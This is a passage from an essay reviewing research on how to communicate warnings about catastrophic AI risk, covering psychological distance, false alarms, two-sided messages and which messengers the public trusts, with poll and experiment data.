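Newcomers had heard fewer of the arguments, so they had more to learn from the talk. But the 60% in the top row represents nine people, and two people account for the fall among experts. The organisers also didn't ask about earlier knowledge until after the event, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known.

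Participants chose from seven ranges, which makes the headline result look larger than it is. Kestin and Soares report a rise in the median from 50% to 70% because the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Over the same hour, the share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%. The average rose six points, which is a fairer summary.

A talk with that title attracts people who are already worried or at least curious. Before it began, the average estimate was already about three times the 16% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey with a similar question. There was no control group, and people gave their second answers anonymously but right after an hour with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. Another 40 attendees answered only the first survey, and some may have left unconvinced. If all 40 had kept their original answers, the average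 rise would have been about four points.

An hour of explanation probably shifted some newcomers' views, but nobody can tell from this event how it would affect people who would never attend.

### What people say when they disagree

In 2023, researchers asked 1,101 Americans on an opt-in panel about that year's one-sentence statement calling extinction risk from AI a global priority, and 342 disagreed with it. The researchers sorted the written reasons of those who disagreed into themes, and one answer could fit several.

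The most common reason, given in 36% of the answers, was that other problems matter more. Climate change came up often, although the statement didn't mention it. In 23% of the answers, people simply said that AI wouldn't cause extinction, and in 22% they said that it wasn't a threat yet. Fewer thought that people would always control AI (9%), that AI wasn't capable of such harm (5%), or that the idea was science fiction (3%). Two of the 342 people objected that AI has no physical body.

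A detailed account of how AI might escape human control answers objections about control, capability and science fiction, but at most about one in six of the people who disagreed with the statement raised any of these. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent may accept every step of the account and still reject the statement, and may also support laws to make AI safer. The statement invited this objection by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so fewer people might have raised it without the comparison.

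Many people also seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction now, nobody needs to worry about it yet. That would follow if there were plenty of time to react, an assumption close to what *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) calls the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. Explaining how a catastrophe would unfold doesn't answer this argument unless the explanation also shows why people might not notice or act in time.

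The reasons people write down may not be their real ones. Some may have disliked the statement at once and looked for a justification afterwards, in which case answering the justification would change little. But the conspiracy experiments succeeded by working from people's stated reasons, which suggests that those reasons are still worth taking seriously.

### Should a warning raise the objections itself?

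A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions the case against. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that two-sided messages persuade better on average than one-sided messages if they answer the objections they raise, and worse if they don't. In one of the analyses, answering objections also made messages more credible on subjects other than advertising. It made no significant difference in advertising, though few studies had tested this.

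In some of its early polls, AI Impacts seems to have accidentally made its arguments less persuasive by listing counterarguments under each one without answering them. Of the 40 people who saw these lists, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* has lists of this kind. One of its arguments is that people who agree on most things today might, given much more power, choose futures that others find catastrophic. It then lists the counterarguments that human values may be fairly similar and that anything that empowers people carries the same danger, and it replies to neither.

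When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance about once in 80 times, so the counterarguments probably reduced persuasion. But AI Impacts compared separate polls rather than randomly assigning people within one, and 40 people is a very small sample. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, as the meta-analyses recommend. The Harvard event came closer to this, since Kestin put objections to Soares and Soares could answer them. But there was no version without the objections, so we can't tell whether raising and answering them helped.

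The gain from answering objections is likely to be modest. A review of 1,149 studies covering 30 choices about how to present a message, such as whether to tell a story or state facts, found a typical correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and persuasion, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The results varied so much that the option that works better on average could easily work worse in a particular campaign.

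Campaigners also have to decide which objections to raise and answer. Few readers already doubt the danger because it sounds like science fiction or because AI has no body, so raising those objections would give most readers a new doubt. It is safer to raise "other problems matter more" and "not yet", which many people already believe. The first is fairly easy to answer, because governments can work on AI and climate change at the same time. "Not yet" is harder to answer, because the reply depends on forecasts of how fast AI will improve.

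## Does it help to make a harm feel soon or close?

Many of the people who rejected the 2023 statement on extinction said that AI wasn't a threat yet. One reply is to give them a near date, and another is to describe the harm as it would happen in their own town. Both assume that people neglect a danger because it feels far away.

### Why distance is supposed to matter

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels to someone. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, describes four ways an event can be distant. It may be a long time away, in another place, happening to someone else, or unlikely to happen. An AI takeover seems far off and unlikely to most people. A flood abroad may be happening today and still feel distant because the victims are strangers.

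Trope and Liberman's theory holds that the further away an event feels, the more abstractly people think about it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people and the couple's love for each other. The day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* describes a 1998 experiment in which Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing things either next year or tomorrow. Those who imagined moving house next year were more likely to see it as starting a new life than as packing boxes.

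Construal level theory predicts only that people will think more concretely about a harm that feels close, not that they will be more alarmed by it. Someone who thinks concretely about climate change may dwell on the price of a heat pump, while someone who thinks about it abstractly may have the reasons for acting in mind. Campaigners often infer that a nearer date will make a harm feel close and easier to picture, and so frighten people into supporting a remedy.

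Even the link between distance and abstraction is in doubt. Across 27 countries and regions, Calderon and colleagues repeated the 1998 experiment with 2,941 people and tested the other three kinds of distance on about 8,800 more. Distance in time made people's descriptions of everyday actions 0.08 standard deviations more abstract, compared with 0.92 in the original. Distance in place and in likelihood had almost no effect. Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, but not after the researchers adjusted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded.

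Critics replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers, and that some translations changed the meaning of the questions. They also found an effect of time in both a reanalysis and a new study. So there may well be a real effect, but it is probably much smaller than the original one.

### Naming a nearer year

Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about a harm when it is expected sooner. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts about job losses from "transformative AI". The texts differed only in the date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. Each described expert predictions that machines could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to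 nurses.

Nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about job loss or increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income, which is a regular payment to everyone. Together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change policy views. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 text significantly increased worry about job loss. The article also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which seems to conflict with the study's abstract.

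Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than an imminent date. They ran the experiment in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away, and few people seem to have expected change so fast. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, surveyed 1,026 Swedes later in 2024. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do every job as well as people, and those who did typically expected it to take more than 20 years. Americans may differ from Swedes, but an American with similar views would have found the 2026 date hard to believe. That doubt would have been justified, since 2026 is nearly over and machines have not replaced nurses.

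The credibility explanation is still a guess, because the experiment did not measure whether people believed the dates. The 2060 result may also be partly chance. The 2060 text had a significant effect and the 2026 text did not, but this doesn't show that 2060 worked better, since one effect may have fallen just above the threshold and the other just below it. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a difference between two dates smaller than about 0.11 SD would usually not be significant. It is also odd that a date 36 years away would make people worry about losing jobs, since most of the adults in the study would have retired by then, though they may have been thinking of their children.

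The experiment tested the effect of reading a near date, which readers may not have believed. If readers of the 2026 text still thought that automation was decades away, the harm never felt close to them, and the experiment did not test the theory about closeness. This makes little difference to campaigners, who can only state a date. But the experiment leaves open whether people who became convinced that a harm was two years away would want stronger policies.

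### Bringing climate change home

Climate researchers have much more experience with making a harm feel close. Guides for campaigners have long advised stressing local and immediate effects. van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little evidence for this advice. Most people already think that climate change is happening now and nearby. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, cites some of the polls behind this conclusion. In one, 82% of Europeans and 76% of Americans said that climate change was affecting their everyday lives, although only 21% of people in a British poll said it had already affected them significantly.

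Making climate change feel closer didn't reliably lead people to do more about it. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) reports that whether a video showed damage nearby or far away made no difference to what viewers intended to do. In some studies, people who saw the harm as affecting distant places were more willing to act. The psychologist Ben Newell, who wrote the UNSW article, instead recommends persuading people that they can do something useful.

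The largest single test gives more support to making a harm feel close. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of changing people's minds, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer increased belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other method. Average belief was already about 86, so there was little room to rise. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* cites this result as evidence that closeness is still promising.

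But the closeness exercise appeared to reduce tree planting. Participants could do a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for every page they finished. People who had done the exercise finished slightly fewer pages than the control group. The exercise was among the longest, so it may just have used up their patience. But when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five other methods increased tree planting and the closeness exercise still did not.

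Smaller experiments have had mixed results. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* found this effect in Germany, but described the results of earlier experiments as inconsistent. Experiments on AI might give a clearer result, because catastrophe from AI still feels remote to many people, whereas many already think of climate change as close.

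### Writing the harm into one's own life

Even a harm with no near date can feel close if people can see how it would affect them. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that helps people write stories about their own lives in a possible future. The program writes an opening based on a participant's answers to questions about herself, and she continues the story. When she pauses, it suggests the next few words, which she can accept or ignore.

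The researchers tested the program in two experiments. In one, with 1,007 people, the As-If group spent about six minutes using the program on a story in which cuts to research training had left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the other, with 894 people, the story was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same subject, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the As-If group scored, in standard deviations.

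| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | Expert-written story | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness | Unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy attitudes | Expert-written story | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The program increased closeness by almost the same amount in both experiments, but it changed policy attitudes much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people's views on science funding were more settled. News outlets had covered science funding about 30 times as much as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's opinions about it. In the science funding experiment, attitudes among people who knew little about the subject rose by 0.32 SD compared with the expert-written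 story, while attitudes among the others hardly changed. This fits the pattern in the nanotechnology and GM food studies, where people who had already formed an opinion interpreted new facts to suit it.

However, the two experiments also asked different questions. In the science experiment, people said how much they had benefited from American science over the past decade and what share of federal spending should go to medical research. A story about a future waiting list gives little reason to change an answer about the past decade. In the satellite experiment, people used seven sliders to rate how important the issue was, how much the government should spend and whether they would vote against politicians who cut the budget. The different questions may explain some of the gap, though Ashkinaze and colleagues found more support for their own explanation than for the alternatives they checked.

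The closeness scores also warrant some caution. Participants rated how clearly they could imagine the harm affecting them just after spending several minutes imagining it, and they weren't asked again a week later.

Vivid details also made some people doubt the stories. In the science experiment, the 14-month wait was among the features participants praised most often, but also among those they criticised most often, since some thought no cancer patient would wait that long. One person called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others got so involved in their own troubles that they lost sight of the policy. A story can therefore have the same problem as a near date, because the detail that makes a harm feel real may also be the one a reader rejects. The method also works whether or not the danger is real, so it could just as easily make people feel close to an invented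 one.

Stories may also help people think of harms they would otherwise miss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to list the possible benefits and harms of a health-related AI system. Some started straight away, some first read short stories about how such a system might help or hurt people, and some also discussed the stories with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm. In the group without stories, three types (damage to health or well-being, loss of a service, and invasion of privacy) made up 79.1% of the answers.

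The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across more types. It rose from 2.33 without stories to 2.93 with them and 3.70 with discussion. These scores are equivalent to having about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types.

This is an early result from groups of about 15 people, mostly with technical backgrounds. The people who read stories also named a wider range of benefits, so the stories broadened their thinking without necessarily making them more worried. Some may have just repeated harms from the stories, but that would still be useful to a campaigner whose audience knows only about privacy risks.

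### What a missed date costs

Another drawback of a near date is that it can pass without the predicted harm. The year 2000 problem is a well-known example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control could fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong when the day came. Many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

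Critics of the spending on Y2K repairs may have been partly right. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of it was unnecessary, because countries and small firms that had done little to prepare also had few problems. But a US Senate committee titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*, and defenders of the repairs point out that less prepared countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that others had fixed. The fault did cause harm in Sheffield, England, where it made a hospital computer miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

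The fixed deadline greatly helped people warning about the Y2K computer bug, because nobody could dispute when the year 2000 would arrive. Engineers also knew how to fix the bug. Warnings about AI have neither advantage, and their predicted dates may have to change several times.

Psychologists call the loss of trust after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect, and most of the evidence for it comes from research on weather. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people play officials deciding whether to salt a town's roads on a series of cold nights. A computer gave them advice based on the forecast, and failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. People who got more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability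 of a freeze to the forecast improved both people's decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory, though not everywhere. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of past warnings had been false alarms. Dow and Cutter (1998) found little sign of the effect among South Carolina residents who had received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in one summer. People may keep trusting warnings after a storm turns away because they can see on the news that it was real.

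False alarms are also unavoidable when the harm is severe. Suppose salting the roads costs $1,000 and an untreated icy night costs $6,000. Salting is worth the money whenever the chance of ice is above one in six. On nights just above that threshold, about five warnings in six will be false alarms, even though they were good advice. The worse the harm, the lower the chance at which a warning makes sense, so good warnings about catastrophe will nearly always look wrong afterwards.

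Predictions about AI have also failed to come true on time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

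Recent AI forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) did worst, expecting far too little progress. AI experts also expected too little but came closer, and the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd's own forecast was too low as well. He had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

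Todd's forecast scores are good evidence that people who dismissed fast progress were wrong. They are weaker evidence about warnings of harm, because many of the forecasts were about test scores and company revenue, and AI could reach a predicted ability on time without causing the predicted harm. The errors were also not independent. A single burst of progress would have made all the low forecasts wrong at once, so the next set could easily be too high.

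### Warning early or warning late

An early warning about a possible harm leaves time to act but may look false for years. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that it won't have happened after five years. Someone who accurately warned of that risk would therefore, more often than not, look like an alarmist by then.

A late warning has more evidence behind it, but by then people have built habits and companies have built businesses around the technology. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. Australia's social media ban came after most teenagers had joined the platforms, and most of them stayed. Habits don't always prevent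 change, though. Americans had dozens of spray cans at home in 1974 and gave up the harmful ones within a few years.

A warner can convey urgency without naming a single year. She can give a probability along with a date, as the better road forecasts did, although people judge small probabilities badly and can't tell from one event whether the probability was right. She can also tie the warning to a sign that everyone could observe, such as an AI system passing an agreed test of whether it can help make weapons. That kind of warning doesn't go out of date, but the sign might come too late, or people might disagree about whether it had come.

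A speaker can also talk about how long a remedy would take. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. If a treaty on AI took as long, a harm expected in 15 years would need attention almost immediately. A speaker could use this argument with people who say "not yet" without asking them to believe the harm is near, but it seems not to have been tested.

Menon and Zhang's results are mildly reassuring for anyone who expects a harm to be decades away, because the 2060 text worried readers at least as much as the others did, and there was no sign that a nearer date would have increased support for action. Someone who expects the harm within two years has a harder choice, because many people may not believe her real date, and giving a later one to sound reasonable would mislead them about how much time they have.

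## Whose warnings are believed?

Few people can check a forecast about advanced AI for themselves, so they judge the forecaster instead. Source credibility is how expert and honest an audience thinks a messenger is. Someone can have one quality without the other. For example, a company's chief engineer may know a product better than anyone but have reasons to mislead the public about it, while a worried parent may be sincere but know almost nothing about it.

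### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. The articles were about antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94% of students had called Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1% had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

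The table shows results for 61 students who each read four articles. The net change in opinion is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which a student moved away from it.

| Outcome | Trusted sources | Distrusted sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers about the facts, straight after reading | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Net change in opinion, straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
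| Net change in opinion, four weeks later | 12.3% | 14.0% |

In a study by Hovland and Weiss, students learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, but at first they mostly rejected the distrusted sources' conclusions. Four weeks later, this difference in persuasion had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students had stopped connecting the argument with the person who made it, so they no longer had that reason to reject it. Psychologists call the delayed gain in a distrusted source's influence the sleeper effect.

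The sleeper effect isn't dependable. In 1953 Hovland and Herbert Kelman reminded some listeners of the speaker's identity three weeks after a talk, and the trusted speaker regained his advantage. Later research found the effect mainly when the arguments were strong and people heard them before learning that the source was unreliable. The Yale sample was also small, and on the topic of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine. No students read the articles without a name, so we can't tell whether the trusted names made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted names made them less so.

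A messenger's credibility seems to matter most to people who have no opinion yet, and its effect on them fades quickly. Many people have not formed an opinion about catastrophic AI risk, so a well-chosen messenger might sway them at first, but that influence might be gone within a month.

### Speaking against one's own interest

Listeners also consider what a speaker has to gain. Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* notes that people with nothing to gain seem more trustworthy, and cites an experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an interview in which either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued for strengthening or weakening the powers of courts and prosecutors. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker powers,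 but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when both argued for stronger ones.

This response is sensible because a warning is informative only if the speaker would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, so a listener initially gives each one a 10% chance of being dangerous. One warner gains by warning, perhaps through donations or publicity, while another loses, perhaps by driving customers away.

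| Illustrative numbers | Warner who gains by warning | Warner who loses by warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of warning if the technology is dangerous | 90% | 50% |
| Chance of warning if it is safe | 60% | 5% |
| Warnings about the 100 dangerous technologies | 90 | 50 |
| Warnings about the 900 safe technologies | 540 | 45 |
| Belief in danger after a warning | 90 ÷ 630 = 14% | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% |
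| Belief in danger after silence | 10 ÷ 370 = 3% | 50 ÷ 905 = 6% |

Suppose someone who loses by warning misses half the dangerous technologies, but is ten times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one. Someone else doesn't lose by warning, and is only 1.5 times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one. The first person's warning is much stronger evidence of danger, because the strength of that evidence depends on this ratio and not on how many dangerous technologies she catches.

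Several warnings can add up, but only if they are independent. If five people who benefit from giving a warning all did so for separate reasons, belief would rise from 10% to about 46%. If all five were responding to the same incentive, the last four warnings would add nothing, and belief would rise only to about 14%.

The listener has to guess these rates, and reasonable people can guess differently. Anyone who thinks campaigners make their living from alarm will count them among the people who gain from it. Nate Soares had a book to sell when he spoke at Harvard, and an organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe needs donors to believe the danger is real. These interests give a sceptic a reason to discount the warning, though they don't make it false.

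### Company leaders who warn about their own products

The heads of AI companies are among the best-known people warning about AI, and it isn't obvious whether they gain or lose by it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, replied that Amodei was right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed, but said he meant slower progress, not a halt.

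On one reading, these leaders are speaking against their own interest. A warning can put off customers, bring regulation and turn neighbours against new data centres, so a leader who cared only about sales might well keep quiet. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion were blocked or delayed in 2025, and that consumer sentiment could strengthen the opposition. Axios' poll with Harris also found that executives' predictions of job losses are adding to public apprehension (Axios, 2026).

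Others see the warnings as advertising. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a company worth a trillion dollars has to be selling something enormously powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. He notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are considering selling shares to the public. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the former technology executive Steve Dowling calls such talk partly fundraising and partly ego. Altman described Amodei's warnings as "fear-based marketing" in April, five months before he endorsed the call to slow down.

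Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, and he doesn't accuse the leaders of lying. But his evidence is about the industry's incentives, and he doesn't show that any warning brought in a customer or an investor. He studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests the companies expect usefulness to sell better than danger. Investors may respond differently, though.

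A more hostile version of this reading is that the companies want rules that suit them. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, told Amodei and Altman that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. If they didn't slow down, he wrote, their call was a bid for "regulatory capture" (bending regulation to serve the industry) or an election-season trick. Vice President JD Vance similarly told companies to stop if they think they are building Frankenstein's monster.

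Sacks has a point that slowing down alone would be much better evidence of a company's sincerity than asking for a law, because the company would give up a lot. But slowing down alone may let a rival take the lead without making anyone safer. Even a sincere leader might therefore wait for a rule that binds everyone, so not going first is weak evidence of bad faith.

DuPont stood to profit from selling replacements for CFCs when it supported limits on them in 1986, even though its support seemed to go against its interest. The ozone layer was thinning whatever the company's motives were. Considering why someone is giving a warning helps listeners who have no other evidence, but it can't settle whether the danger is real.

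Most Americans seem to believe AI executives' warnings, though most also seem to distrust the executives. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of voters said AI executives are "telling the truth about real dangers". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults in which only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings of existential risk were a marketing stunt. Yet Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the 60% and 74% figures apply to the same public, at least a third of Americans believe these executives about the danger while distrusting them in general.

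People would answer like this if they saw the warnings as statements against interest, like the criminal's request for stronger courts, or if they already feared AI and were glad to hear an insider agree. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, students who already shared a distrusted source's view thought its conclusion justified in 51% of cases, compared with 37% for the other students. The messaging firm Engagious (2026) found that citing company leaders' warnings was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

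People can also believe a warning without trusting the speaker to deal with the danger. In Slingshot Strategies' survey, Musk's claim that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk, and several remarked unprompted that he was building the technology he warned about.

People are even more suspicious of the remedies companies propose. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% of adults said the regulations AI companies propose are mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% said they are mainly meant to protect the public, and a third said they didn't know enough to judge. Campaigners might therefore do well to quote company leaders on the danger and someone else on the solution, though nobody seems to have tested this.

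### Scientists and journalists

Scientists seem the obvious alternative, but Americans think less of AI scientists than of other scientists. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed national samples of about 1,500 to 1,700 adults. Respondents rated scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 qualities, and the table gives five of them. Higher scores are more favourable, including on unintended consequences.

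| Quality | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Overcome their biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |

The public rates AI scientists only slightly below scientists in general on expertise, but further below on honesty and motives. Going by the published standard errors, the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation for competence and about half a standard deviation for trustworthiness. Walter and colleagues put most emphasis on unintended consequences, but in 2025 the gap on trustworthiness was slightly larger. The scores hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so familiarity with chatbots hasn't raised them.

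AI scientists have one advantage in that opinions of them barely depend on politics. Liberals rated them 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with gaps of 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. A warning from an AI scientist is therefore less likely to be dismissed by people on one political side.

The survey didn't ask how people would react to a warning. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless might ignore them, or might be more struck when one of them says the work is dangerous. People may also picture company employees when they hear "AI scientist". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The sources Americans trusted most for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits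 and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People who knew little about what AI can do were about as willing to trust company executives and engineers as university researchers.

An experiment can distinguish the messengers people say they trust from those who persuade them. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly gave 2,142 Americans a text on how AI helps the environment, a text on how AI harms it, or nothing. Half of the texts came from a scientist reporting findings and half from a news outlet reporting scientists' findings. Participants then rated how AI would affect the environment from −100 to 100.

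The negative text lowered the average by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points from either source. Support for regulating AI companies rose by about 5 points after the negative text. The effects of the scientist and the journalist differed significantly on only one of many outcomes, a preference for fridges with built-in AI, and one such difference would be expected by chance among so many comparisons.

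This is good evidence that the content of a message can matter much more than who signs it, but not that the messenger never matters. The journalist was passing on scientists' findings, so both versions relied on the same expertise, and neither messenger had an obvious reason to lie. Hovland and Weiss, by contrast, compared sources as different as Oppenheimer and *Pravda*. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 430 people, and the experiment would probably have missed a difference between two messengers smaller than about 0.13 SD.

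Experiments with AI as the messenger suggest that an accusation of bias weakens a message more than a change in its stated author does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written the message, some read that a human expert had, and some saw no label. The AI label didn't make the messages less persuasive.

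But DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that attacking a source's motives did make it less persuasive. They had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT. People who first read that the chatbot was politically biased against their side changed their minds less. *Aerosol Age* tried something similar when it suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

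### Former employees, clergy, doctors and politicians

A former employee like Coxon has an insider's knowledge and has given up a job, which puts him closer to the warner who loses by warning. But in a large company, someone may well resign with a public warning even if there is no danger. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is over 99%. A single resignation would then be almost no evidence of danger, and a listener would do better to ask whether unusually many people are leaving, or what those who leave have seen.

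Religious leaders, by contrast, have little technical expertise and no product to sell. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV wrote in his first encyclical, a formal letter to the Catholic Church, that AI "needs to be disarmed". The US bishops' conference's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that he had first listened to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agree more with statements about AI by the Pope and by the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The three men said different things, so this comparison can't show whether voters were responding to the speaker or to his opinion.

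Doctors have a better record in public health. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, researchers randomly chose American counties where Facebook users would see many short videos of doctors and nurses asking people to stay at home. People in those counties travelled slightly less, and infections were about 3.5% lower. But the researchers didn't test videos of other speakers for comparison, and a doctor's authority may not carry over from a virus to a computer program.

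The evidence on politicians comes mostly from studies of climate change. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs, in *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), randomly varied whether Republicans, Democrats or scientists corrected a false claim. As with Walster's criminal, speaking against the expected position made the message more persuasive, and corrections from Republicans did most to make people accept the scientific consensus.

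This technique needs parties with known, opposing positions, and on AI they hardly have them yet. During the 2024 presidential campaign, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would handle various issues better than Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans differed by 65 points on regulating AI, a large gap but the smallest on any issue tested. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

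Republicans and Democrats may be moving apart on AI. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios suggests that Trump's enthusiasm may be reassuring his supporters, although a poll can't show that. If he is reassuring them, a prominent Democrat who warns about AI might win over Democrats but make Republicans more convinced that the cause is partisan.

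No published experiment seems to have tested whether people respond differently to the same warning about AI when it comes from a former employee, a priest or a politician. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and campaigners choose these messengers on little more than intuition.

### Can trust in regulators lower concern?

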